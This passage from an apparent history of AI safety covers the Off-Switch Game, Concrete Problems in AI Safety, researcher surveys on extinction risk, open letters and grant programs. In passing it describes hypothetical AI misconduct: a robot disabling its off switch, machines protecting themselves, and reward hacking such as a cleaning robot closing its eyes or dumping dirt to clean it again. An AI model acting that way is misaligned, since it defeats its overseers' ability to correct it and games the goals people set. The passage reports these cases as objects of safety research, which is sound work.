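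The two groups made different assumptions, which is why they seem to disagree about uncertainty. In the Berkeley game, the robot already has the right aim, to do whatever is good for the human, and it correctly treats her decision as evidence of what that is. The drug-dispensing agent has the wrong aim and is uncertain only about how to achieve it, so people's objections give it no evidence against the drugs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model for future work, and warned that a robot with other ways of learning what people want might disable the switch, find out for itself, and only then decide whether to act.

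### What the translation gained and lost

Before 2015, people argued about whether a machine would "want" to survive without being programmed to. "The Off-Switch Game" shows that the answer depends on how uncertain the robot is and how often the human is wrong, and gives a formula for where the answer changes. Anyone who disagrees can say which assumption they would change and work out what follows.

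But the game leaves out most of what worried Good. His machine influenced who became its operator, whereas the robot in the game can't change the human's error rate. The game also has only one human and one decision. And it assumes that the machine aims at what is good for people, though building such a machine is the hardest part of the control problem.

The game represents a catastrophe only as a number. In the example above, a disaster could be represented by replacing −20 with −1,000,000. The robot should then defer only if the human's error rate is below about 0.004%, and otherwise switch itself off. This is reasonable advice, but the calculation is the same whether the disaster is a ruined company or human extinction.

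Someone might have done this work decades earlier, because its main mathematical tool already existed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their main result closely parallels a theorem that free information never makes the best available decision worse on average. Good had published a short proof of that theorem in 1967, three years before his story about the power switch. He had both the warning and the tool, but he didn't connect them in print. The proof didn't require a computer, though the Berkeley group did take the idea of treating human behavior as evidence about a machine's goal from much later research on machines that learn goals by watching people.

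### Research agendas, 2016 to 2020

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described five problems, with a cleaning robot as the running example:

- *Avoiding negative side effects:* the robot shouldn't knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- *Avoiding reward hacking:* if it earns its reward for seeing no mess, it shouldn't close its eyes.
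- *Scalable oversight:* it should learn to do the job properly even though people can check only a little of its work.
- *Safe exploration:* it can experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- *Robustness to distributional shift:* what it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The first is the problem Weld and Etzioni had raised 22 years earlier, now applied to machines that learn. The second is close to the reward button McCarthy had described to Michie in 1972. All five problems meet the standard of a system, a quantity and a test. For example, researchers could build a small simulated world with a vase in it, train an agent, and count how often it broke the vase. None of the problems required a machine more intelligent than a person, and few AI researchers had to change their view of the singularity to find them interesting.

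In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) credit the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda. Scalable oversight has since become a research field. One of its best-known methods is debate, in which an AI system defends its answer against another system, and the judge is a person who couldn't have checked the answer directly.

The drawback was that the original worry became hard to see. Four years after *Concrete Problems*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda in which existential risk from AI was "explicitly discussed at length". They had reviewed five earlier agendas, including *Concrete Problems* and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The latter title clearly implies concern about the danger,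 so their claim depends heavily on the words "explicitly" and "at length".

Critch and Krueger suggested several reasons. Existential safety affects so many people that it is a difficult goal for any single researcher. Computer scientists had no custom of writing about the harm their work might do, and the idea had first become popular as science fiction. Their most interesting suggestion was that most of the relevant research also applies to smaller problems, so researchers explain it in terms of those problems to be concrete. If so, anyone who relies only on the stated purposes of technical papers will undercount the research motivated by worry about general AI. But many researchers who worked on side effects may simply have cared about side effects, and readers can't tell from the papers which motive they had.

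Their own report examined 29 research directions and explained how each might help prevent human extinction or make it more likely. Even they said they weren't trying to show that extinction was likely.

Within five years, Harding and Kirk-Giannini made the opposite complaint, arguing that people in AI safety too often defined their field by catastrophic risks from future systems and treated research on present harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, as marginal.

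## Surveys of AI researchers, 1972 to 2026

Surveys are the most direct test of one common explanation for the slow response, that AI researchers ignored the danger because they thought it was negligible. They reach hundreds of researchers who never published on the control problem. Technical papers rarely show how worried their authors are, and organisers picked the people who attended the two meetings.

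### Michie's poll and the thirty years after it

The 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, whose forecasts Muehlhauser cited, also covered danger. Donald Michie published the answers in 1973. *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI forecasts, leaves open whether he ran the poll himself. Powell found that Michie reused his Lake Como questions, so he almost certainly did. Michie published too little about his method for anyone to calculate a response rate.

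About half of those who answered the question on a "take-over" by intelligent machines called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming". Most of the group also thought that success in machine intelligence would improve human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither.

In 1972, roughly half of the computer scientists who answered did not consider a takeover a negligible risk. The wording makes this hard to interpret more exactly, because someone who put the risk at 2% had to decide whether that was "negligible" or "substantial", and two people with the same opinion could easily have chosen differently.

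The same people thought general AI was a long way off. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, counted 63 answers to the timing question in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015). Their median was fifty years, longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys. Anyone who expected a substantial danger in 2022 could reasonably have put off working on it in 1972. But the totals don't show whether the people who feared a takeover also thought general AI was distant.

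*Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), presented the next year, was a Delphi study of future AI products and their effects on society. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and see the group's answers in between. Focusing on products suits the study of near-term consequences, because a product has a likely date, buyers, and workers it might replace, but it suits the control problem much less well. The paper also includes a table on human-level AI that appears to be Michie's data. A later collection of forecasts listed the table as a separate poll, which Grace pointed out was probably an accidental duplicate. There therefore seems to have been only one survey about human-level machines in the early 1970s.

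Grace knew of no other survey on human-level AI from the roughly three decades after Michie's. This gap is serious because the field's response was slowest in those decades. Nobody can now find out what a typical AI researcher in 1985 thought about losing control of a machine. Later surveys can't be used instead, since most respondents joined the field long afterward.

### When general AI will come, and whether it is dangerous

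In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups, and 170 of the 549 people they contacted (31%) replied. Their paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, came out in 2014. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2040.

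They also asked people to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average for the worst outcome was 18%. People who had attended conferences on general AI gave it 24%, and they pulled the overall average up because they made up 72 of the 170 respondents. The group drawn from the hundred most-cited authors in AI gave it 8%. That is the better figure for what leading AI researchers believed, though only 29 of the hundred replied.

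Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought that surveys like this one gave the public the wrong impression. In 2016 he polled the Fellows of AAAI, senior researchers whom the association has honoured for their work. He wrote to 193 of them, and 80 (41%) answered. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought people would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. In an *MIT Technology Review* article headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", Etzioni added the last two groups together and reported that 92.5% of the Fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

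Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in the same magazine under the title "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked about risk. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 30 years and was terrified of it would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 300 years and looked forward to it. They also objected to describing "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

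Dafoe and Russell were right about this, but the poll is still useful evidence about timing. Of the 80 Fellows who answered, 54 thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away and 20 thought it would never come. About three quarters therefore thought it would come eventually, so most did not dismiss the idea, which fits poorly with Etzioni's headline. The answers do suggest that few senior researchers felt any urgency in 2016.

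### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of surveys began the same year, when Grace and several colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers of the 352 who responded, about 21% of those contacted. AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times with almost the same questions, so it is the only series that can show how opinion has changed.

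Its definition of high-level machine intelligence is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be extremely good and a 5% chance that it would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

The respondents were more doubtful about an intelligence explosion. Half of them thought the argument for one had at most a 40% chance of being broadly correct, while 29% gave it more than 60%. The "overall skepticism" that the 2009 AAAI panel reported fairly describes the first group but leaves out the second. Many of the doubters evidently still thought advanced AI could end very badly without an intelligence explosion.

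Respondents then read an excerpt from an argument that Russell had published online, which combined Wiener's worry about badly stated goals with Omohundro's about machines that protect themselves. Seventy percent said the argument pointed to an important problem, and 39% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. But 63% said that working on it at the time was less valuable or much less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only about 8% said it was more valuable.

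This result explains more about the delay than any other survey result. Most of these researchers accepted that the problem was real and important, and most thought other work should come first. The survey doesn't show why. They may have thought that it was too early to work on the problem, that it was too vague, or that somebody else would do the work better.

The table below compares the four rounds. It leaves out the other surveys in this section, because their definitions or samples were too different.

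| Answers collected | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Even chance that all occupations can be automated by | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 | not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

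The last column shows how likely respondents thought future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

AI Impacts published the results of the fourth round in September 2026, 21 months after it collected the answers. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes this round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

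The median estimate for extinction or something similar had doubled from 5% to 10%, but this overstates the change, since the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave a figure of 10% or more across the different versions of the question. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump straight from 5% to 10% when that share passes one half. If a few dozen people had answered differently, the median would probably have moved much less.

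In 2016, surveyed AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 45 years. By the end of 2024, that estimate had fallen to 18 years. Most of the change came after 2022, when AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported a date of 2059, only two years earlier than the 2016 forecast. The researchers who answered in late 2024 had not seen the systems released in 2025 or 2026, so their forecasts are already dated.

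### How the wording changes the answer

The dates in the table's two columns should be much closer together than they are. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in every occupation, so it should be possible to automate all occupations by the first date at the latest. Yet the second date was 69 years later than the first in the 2023 round and 56 years later in the 2024 round.

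The team assigned people to one question or the other at random, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions on average. The difference in their answers must therefore come mainly from the questions. Perhaps "occupation" made people think about particular jobs, and about how hard it would be to replace a surgeon or a priest, but AI Impacts has said it isn't clear why the gap is so large. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, also from AI Impacts, recommends combining the two sets of answers and showing the range of responses instead of a single date.

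This difference matters for the argument about delay, because a researcher who goes by the first date has 18 years to solve the control problem, and one who goes by the second has 74. The same researcher might give either date, depending on how the survey question is worded.

Reports about the surveys can add to the confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) correctly describes the gap of more than 69 years, but it gives Müller and Bostrom's definition for the AI Impacts question. Their definition only requires a machine to do most jobs as well as a typical person, not to beat everyone at everything, so a forecaster might well expect such a machine decades sooner.

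In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts also asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median was 10%, against 5% for the general question, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the wider one that includes it. Mentioning loss of control probably reminds people of a way disaster could happen, which makes it seem more likely.

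Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect in a 2023 study. They first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of the chance of extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. A drop of six orders would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

Grace discusses this result in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she defends her survey against its critics. She argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also observes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't, whereas the Karger result would suggest that people lower their estimates as they think more. These points are reasonable, but people who already believe a risk is high are also more likely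 to spend time thinking about it. The safest reading is that "5%" means "I don't rule this out", so it should not be used in calculations as if it were a measurement.

### Who answers

Most people who receive a survey ignore it, and those who reply may be unusually worried. Self-selection can have a very large effect on the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average answer of 50.5% to a question about extinction before the event began. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave an average of 16.2% to almost the same question. The audience answered more than two years later and chose from ranges instead of typing a number, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who worry about extinction are more likely to attend an event about it.

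Critics suspected that something similar had inflated the AI Impacts figures. Scientific American, for example, covered the 2023 results in an article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts offers a good deal of evidence against this. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid participants. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few could have quit over the extinction questions. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

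Grace's best evidence comes from people who had thought about those impacts "very little" or "a little", which meant that the subject had come up in a few conversations at most. They are unlikely to have filled in the form out of anxiety about extinction, and their median answer was also 5%.

This is a strong reply to the charge of bias, but it weakens the survey in another way. If people who barely remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may reflect very little thought. A 5% estimate from someone who has never considered the problem is poor evidence that the risk is 5%. It is not much better as evidence of a firm belief that might have changed how he spent his career.

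The surveys also can't show what the people who didn't reply believed. In the 2024 round, about 760 researchers, or 51% of the 1,489 who answered a question about extinction, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, those 760 would still be just under 4% of the researchers invited. That is a small part of the field, but far more people than have ever attended a meeting like the one at Lake Como.

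The sample may also leave out some of the best-informed researchers. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies have been publishing less in the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Cian O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey about 50% larger than the biggest AI Impacts round. It seems to be the study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio describes, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. AI Impacts criticises the survey's 4% response rate and the way O'Donovan's team excluded about a fifth of the completed responses. AI Impacts runs a rival survey, so it is not a neutral judge, but a 4% response rate does leave a lot of room for bias.

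The 3% is consistent with a median of 10%, because someone can believe that there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe this century or next and still be more concerned about something that is already happening. The 2024 AI Impacts round shows the same pattern. Asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% of researchers said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

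A second Delphi study, more than half a century after Firschein's, asked about risks directly. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. The threshold for "catastrophic" was far below extinction and included any financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. The results concern near-term consequences and should not be compared with the percentages from AI Impacts.

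The most recent poll is also one of the smallest. In early October 2026 the technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, says that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Only 7.8% found it not plausible at all. About 22% believed that AGI already existed. Each percentage point represents about one person, and even a perfectly random sample of this size could be off by about ten points. The poll also came soon after a summer of news about AI agents attacking real companies. Still, the results contrast sharply with Etzioni's poll ten years earlier, in which none of the 80 Fellows expected superintelligence within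 a decade.

### Did researchers think the danger was negligible?

In the years for which there are surveys, the slow response of technical research can't be explained mainly by researchers thinking the risk from AI was negligible. Some did think so, including about half of those who answered in 1972, and many respondents in every later survey have given answers close to zero. But even people who expect AI to turn out well often allow for disaster. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and AI Impacts found that nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

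Researchers' support for safety research has also grown, though their views of how dangerous AI is have changed little. In 2016, 47% said safety research should have a higher priority. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019 and reported a share of 68% in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). By the end of 2024 it was 72%. Most of the rise came in the first three years, when expected dates for general AI barely moved. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, and Zhang's group got only 2% with a similar question.

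Part of the increase may come from the wording. Zhang's group described safety research broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Few engineers would oppose that, whatever they think about extinction. A simpler possibility is that researchers found safety research easier to support by 2019 because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in mid-2016, had shown them how to do it.

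It is also much easier to say that the field should do more of something than to do it, and a researcher may sincerely want more safety work but expect other people to do it. In 2016, almost half of the respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, but only about one in twelve thought Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. The two questions don't cover exactly the same research, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

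The surveys were not designed to track whether researchers acted on their opinions in their work. Zhang's group came closest by asking respondents how familiar they were with safety research, on a scale from 0 (had never heard of it) to 4 (very familiar and had worked on it). On average, they reported moderate familiarity. These ratings were self-reported, and someone could reach the middle of the scale by reading a few papers. Finding out how many respondents did any safety research requires looking at what they published and who funded it.

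## Open letters, grants and publication counts, 2014 to 2026

The dates of letters, grants and papers can show when researchers started to act on a danger that many had already acknowledged in surveys. Funding arrived suddenly. In May 2014 four scientists complained that hardly anyone outside a few small institutes was studying the long-term risks of AI. Fourteen months later, 37 teams had won grants from a program meant to change that, though some of them were working on other subjects.

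### A newspaper article in May 2014

On 1 May 2014, the British newspaper The Independent published *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), which used a new Hollywood film about a superhuman machine to argue that people weren't taking AI seriously enough. Stuart Russell was the only AI researcher among the four authors. The others, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, were physicists.

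In a 2014 article, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek expected autonomous weapons first, then economic upheaval, and eventually the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had described. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. They compared AI researchers to people who learn that a superior alien civilization will arrive in a few decades and reply that they will leave the lights on.

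AI researchers had no such announcement, but "a few decades" was in line with the median forecast in Müller and Bostrom's recent survey. The comparison is weaker in another way, because people can decide how fast to build AI but can't delay an alien fleet.

The article ends by inviting everyone to ask what they can do now, a request so vague that no one would object to it. The University of Cambridge (2014) described the article as a call for more research. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were advisers to the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), one of four nonprofit institutes that the article credits with doing serious research. They were therefore promoting work they were affiliated with, although their criticism of everyone else was largely accurate.

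### The Puerto Rico meeting and its letter

In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer organization with Tegmark as its president, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Staff from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy attended, and thought the meeting had attracted prominent people with no previous record of interest in AI safety and persuaded many of them to take the subject more seriously. Open Philanthropy later gave the institute money, so this assessment comes from a sympathetic observer.

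The meeting produced an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories recommended more research to make sure that increasingly capable AI systems "do what we want them to do", and said there were "concrete research directions that can be pursued today". The letter helps measure the delay because it shows that many of the field's leaders believed, by January 2015, that it was no longer too early to start. It doesn't show when the work first became possible.

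According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January, including the president of AAAI and DeepMind's three founders. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) later that year, and eventually reached 11,251. The first 70 are better evidence about the field than the thousands who followed, because the later total gives little indication of how many signatories did AI research.

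The letter's signatories include Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the 2009 AAAI panel, and Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who had written the 1994 "call to arms". A year after signing, Etzioni published an article denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat.

He wasn't contradicting himself, because the letter doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. Tegmark had circulated it to find common ground between people who feared superintelligent machines and people like Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was damaging the field. A signature is evidence that someone wanted more research on making AI reliable and useful, but not that they were worried about the control problem.

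### The attached research priorities

The long-term worries were in a longer document with the same title, which the letter recommended. In its published version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, began with short-term subjects such as unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. They then divided the computer science into four problems:

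- *Verification:* proving that a system has the properties its designers specified.
- *Validity:* making sure that a system with those properties doesn't also do something unwanted.
- *Security:* preventing outsiders from manipulating it.
- *Control:* keeping people able to correct it once it is running.

The difference between the first two is the most important. A proof about a system has the form

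if the environment satisfies assumption φ, then the system's behavior satisfies requirement ψ.

Even if such a proof is flawless, the system can still be harmful, because the assumption may be false or the requirement may be wrong. The assumption is false if, for example, engineers prove that a car will stop in time on a dry road and the road is icy. The requirement is wrong if ψ requires a robot vacuum cleaner to pick up as much dirt as possible, since the robot can satisfy ψ by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. The designers should have required a clean floor. Wiener's bottle factory fails in the same way. No proof can catch this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

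For the long-term part, Russell and colleagues needed a reason to study machines that might never exist. They argued that the chance of building such machines didn't have to be high, only more than negligible, just as a small chance of fire is enough to justify home insurance. They added that experts have a poor record of declaring things impossible. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. (AI researchers had made the opposite mistake at least as often, as Simon did in 1957.)

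The insurance argument leaves something out. An insurer pays a known sum after a fire, but research may turn out to be useless. Research is worth its cost only if

chance of disaster × size of the loss × fraction of the loss that the research prevents > cost of the research.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and the research costs $10 million. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the research has to prevent more than 0.1% of it to be worth its cost. That seems easy to achieve, but a skeptic who thinks nobody can yet do useful work on the problem would expect the research to prevent none of the loss, however large the disaster.

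Russell and colleagues could point such a skeptic to at least one problem, how to verify a machine that repeatedly rewrites itself. Each version would have to show that the next one is reliable, but Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently powerful formal system from showing this about a similar system in the obvious way. Gödel published the theorem in 1931, so mathematicians could have started on this problem long before 2015.

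### The grants of 2015

On 15 January, days after the letter appeared, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for a research program. CSER (2015) reported that most of it would go to technical AI research. Musk said in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* that he was agreeing with "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

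Musk's donation is the clearest case of one of these letters producing a concrete result, but the connection is weaker than he suggested. He was already advising CSER, had publicly warned about AI the year before, and had signed the letter himself. The letter probably affected when he gave and how respectable the gift looked more than whether he was willing to give.

The institute asked for proposals and received nearly 300. On 1 July, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight. Open Philanthropy called the program the first to explicitly offer grants for mainstream academic work on the subject. If so, the first such program came 56 years after Good's report.

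Even for this single program, the total depends on what is counted. The headline figure of $11 million combined Musk's gift with $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. The July announcement was for about $7 million over three years, and the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later listed $6.5 million in first-round awards. Adding up funding from press releases could easily overstate what researchers received by more than half.

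The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a research center on AI strategy and policy. Some of the other projects clearly concerned general AI. Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of "Corrigibility", studied how to align superintelligent systems with human interests. Seth Baum planned to map the routes to superintelligent AI using fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to trace how a failure could happen. AI Impacts also received a grant. Other winners studied legal liability, AI's effects on the economy, and human control of autonomous weapons.

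Many projects could serve either purpose. Tom Dietterich proposed algorithms that detect situations their designers hadn't foreseen, behave cautiously and ask a person for help. Such algorithms would be useful in a self-driving car and in a machine more capable than its operators.

One winner, Owen Cotton-Barratt, studied when safety research should happen. He pointed out that people can leave work on distant problems until later, when more researchers may be available, but work that would help if dangerous systems arrive soon has to happen now. He also thought researchers are better at answering questions close at hand. Both points favor working on the near term, though he recognized that truly powerful systems were probably many years away and would probably use different designs.

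### What the grants achieved

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) cites the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grant winners had organized or attended. But the reviewers had become more worried that some researchers were relabelling work they would have done anyway as safety research. The paper count can't show whether this happened, because it would include relabelled work too.

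The reviewers thought four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and nine more were good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. They had low confidence in these judgments. Another eight grants went to people and organizations in effective altruism, a movement that already treated AI risk as a priority, and they thought these recipients would probably have done similar work without the money.

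The sums were also small. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student. Reviewers had told finalists that they were more likely to win if they asked for less than $100,000. Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure to keep budgets low was part of the reason. It thought this might also explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning.

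An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research in the United States, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then pressed the foundation to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), White House reports on AI in 2016 also cited the letter and another from 2015 on autonomous weapons.

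*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016) also had links to the grant program. At least three of its six authors had taken part in the program the year before. Dario Amodei had served on the panel that reviewed the proposals, Paul Christiano had won a grant to study machines that act as a human operator would have told them to, and Jacob Steinhardt had won one for a summer program. They might have written the paper anyway, since all three were evidently interested in the subject already, but the program had brought them money or contacts while they were working on it.

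### Letters since 2023

On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence in which hundreds of signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the two most-cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Horvitz and Selman signed this statement too, fourteen years after their panel's skeptical report.

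David Krueger, co-author of the 2020 ARCHES report, had suggested the one-sentence format. According to an accompanying note, people still found it hard to speak up about extreme risks, and the statement was meant to make this easier.

The sentence is much more direct about extinction than the 2015 letter, but less demanding. It doesn't mention research, money or laws, and a company could sign it without changing anything. Critics suspected the companies of seeking publicity or favorable regulation, and pointed out that some signatories were still funding the technology they warned about.

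Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to the statement by saying that his government was "looking very carefully at this". There is little sign that the statement changed researchers' minds. Their median estimate of the risk in the AI Impacts surveys was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. Someone who already believed in a 5% chance of extinction had good reason to sign, so the statement probably revealed existing opinions more than it changed them.

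Other campaigners moved from asking for research to asking for a halt to development. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The statement has collected more than 134,000 signatures, about twelve times as many as the 2015 letter, but a number that large mostly measures public support.

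In July 2026 another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", launched with signatures from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. Its title refers to the speed of development, which their employers control. Employees who sign such a letter may be risking their careers, unlike a professor who signed in 2015, so each signature is stronger evidence of conviction. But nobody can calculate what share of the workforce would sign without knowing how many people had the chance and declined. Three months is also too short for the letter to have affected published research.

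### How a definition changes the share

The share of AI research that concerns safety depends heavily on the definition. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched them for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then read the title and abstract of each match and judged whether the paper was mainly about safety or ethics. Finally, they sorted the remaining papers by their search terms. The same collection gives four different shares:

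| What counts | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Any safety or ethics term | 11,831 | 11.6% |
| Also mainly about safety or ethics, according to the language model | 6,442 | 6.3% |
| Of those, papers with at least one safety term | 3,483 | 3.4% |
| Of those, papers with safety terms and no ethics terms | 2,874 | 2.8% |

The widest definition gives a share four times as large as the narrowest. The first total may be slightly wrong, because the figures for the separate conferences add up to 11,746. In a test on 225 papers sorted by hand, the safety terms also picked up 41% of the papers that weren't about safety, so the second filter, a language model, was necessary. It kept 98% of the matches from one large machine-learning conference but only 35% of those from the language-processing conferences. A difference that large may mean that the search worked differently from one conference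 to another.

The combined share for safety and ethics also depends on which conferences are included. Three of the twelve specialize in ethics, fairness or trustworthy AI. They published fewer than 2% of the papers in the collection but 23% of those that passed both filters. Without them, the combined share falls from 6.3% to 4.9%.

None of these figures measures research on long-term consequences. The language model's instructions used a new method for making chatbots produce less harmful content as an example of a safety paper. This is useful work on a product people already use, but it would count the same as a paper on keeping control of a machine more capable than its operators. Even 2.8% therefore probably overestimates the share of papers at these conferences that respond to Good's warning.

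### What peer-reviewed safety papers are about

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, examined a smaller set of papers more closely. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed references to and from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems*. From the resulting 2,783 papers, they removed those that were too specialized or gave no clear safety motive, and read the remaining 383 in full.

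Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight groups by kind of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, as when a program misclassifies a blurred photograph. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained the work on corrigibility and on machines that tamper with their own reward, along with a few papers that discuss existential risk directly. They concluded that AI safety is mostly a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, like the work that keeps aircraft and medicines safe, and that people who doubt the existential risk have good reason to take part.

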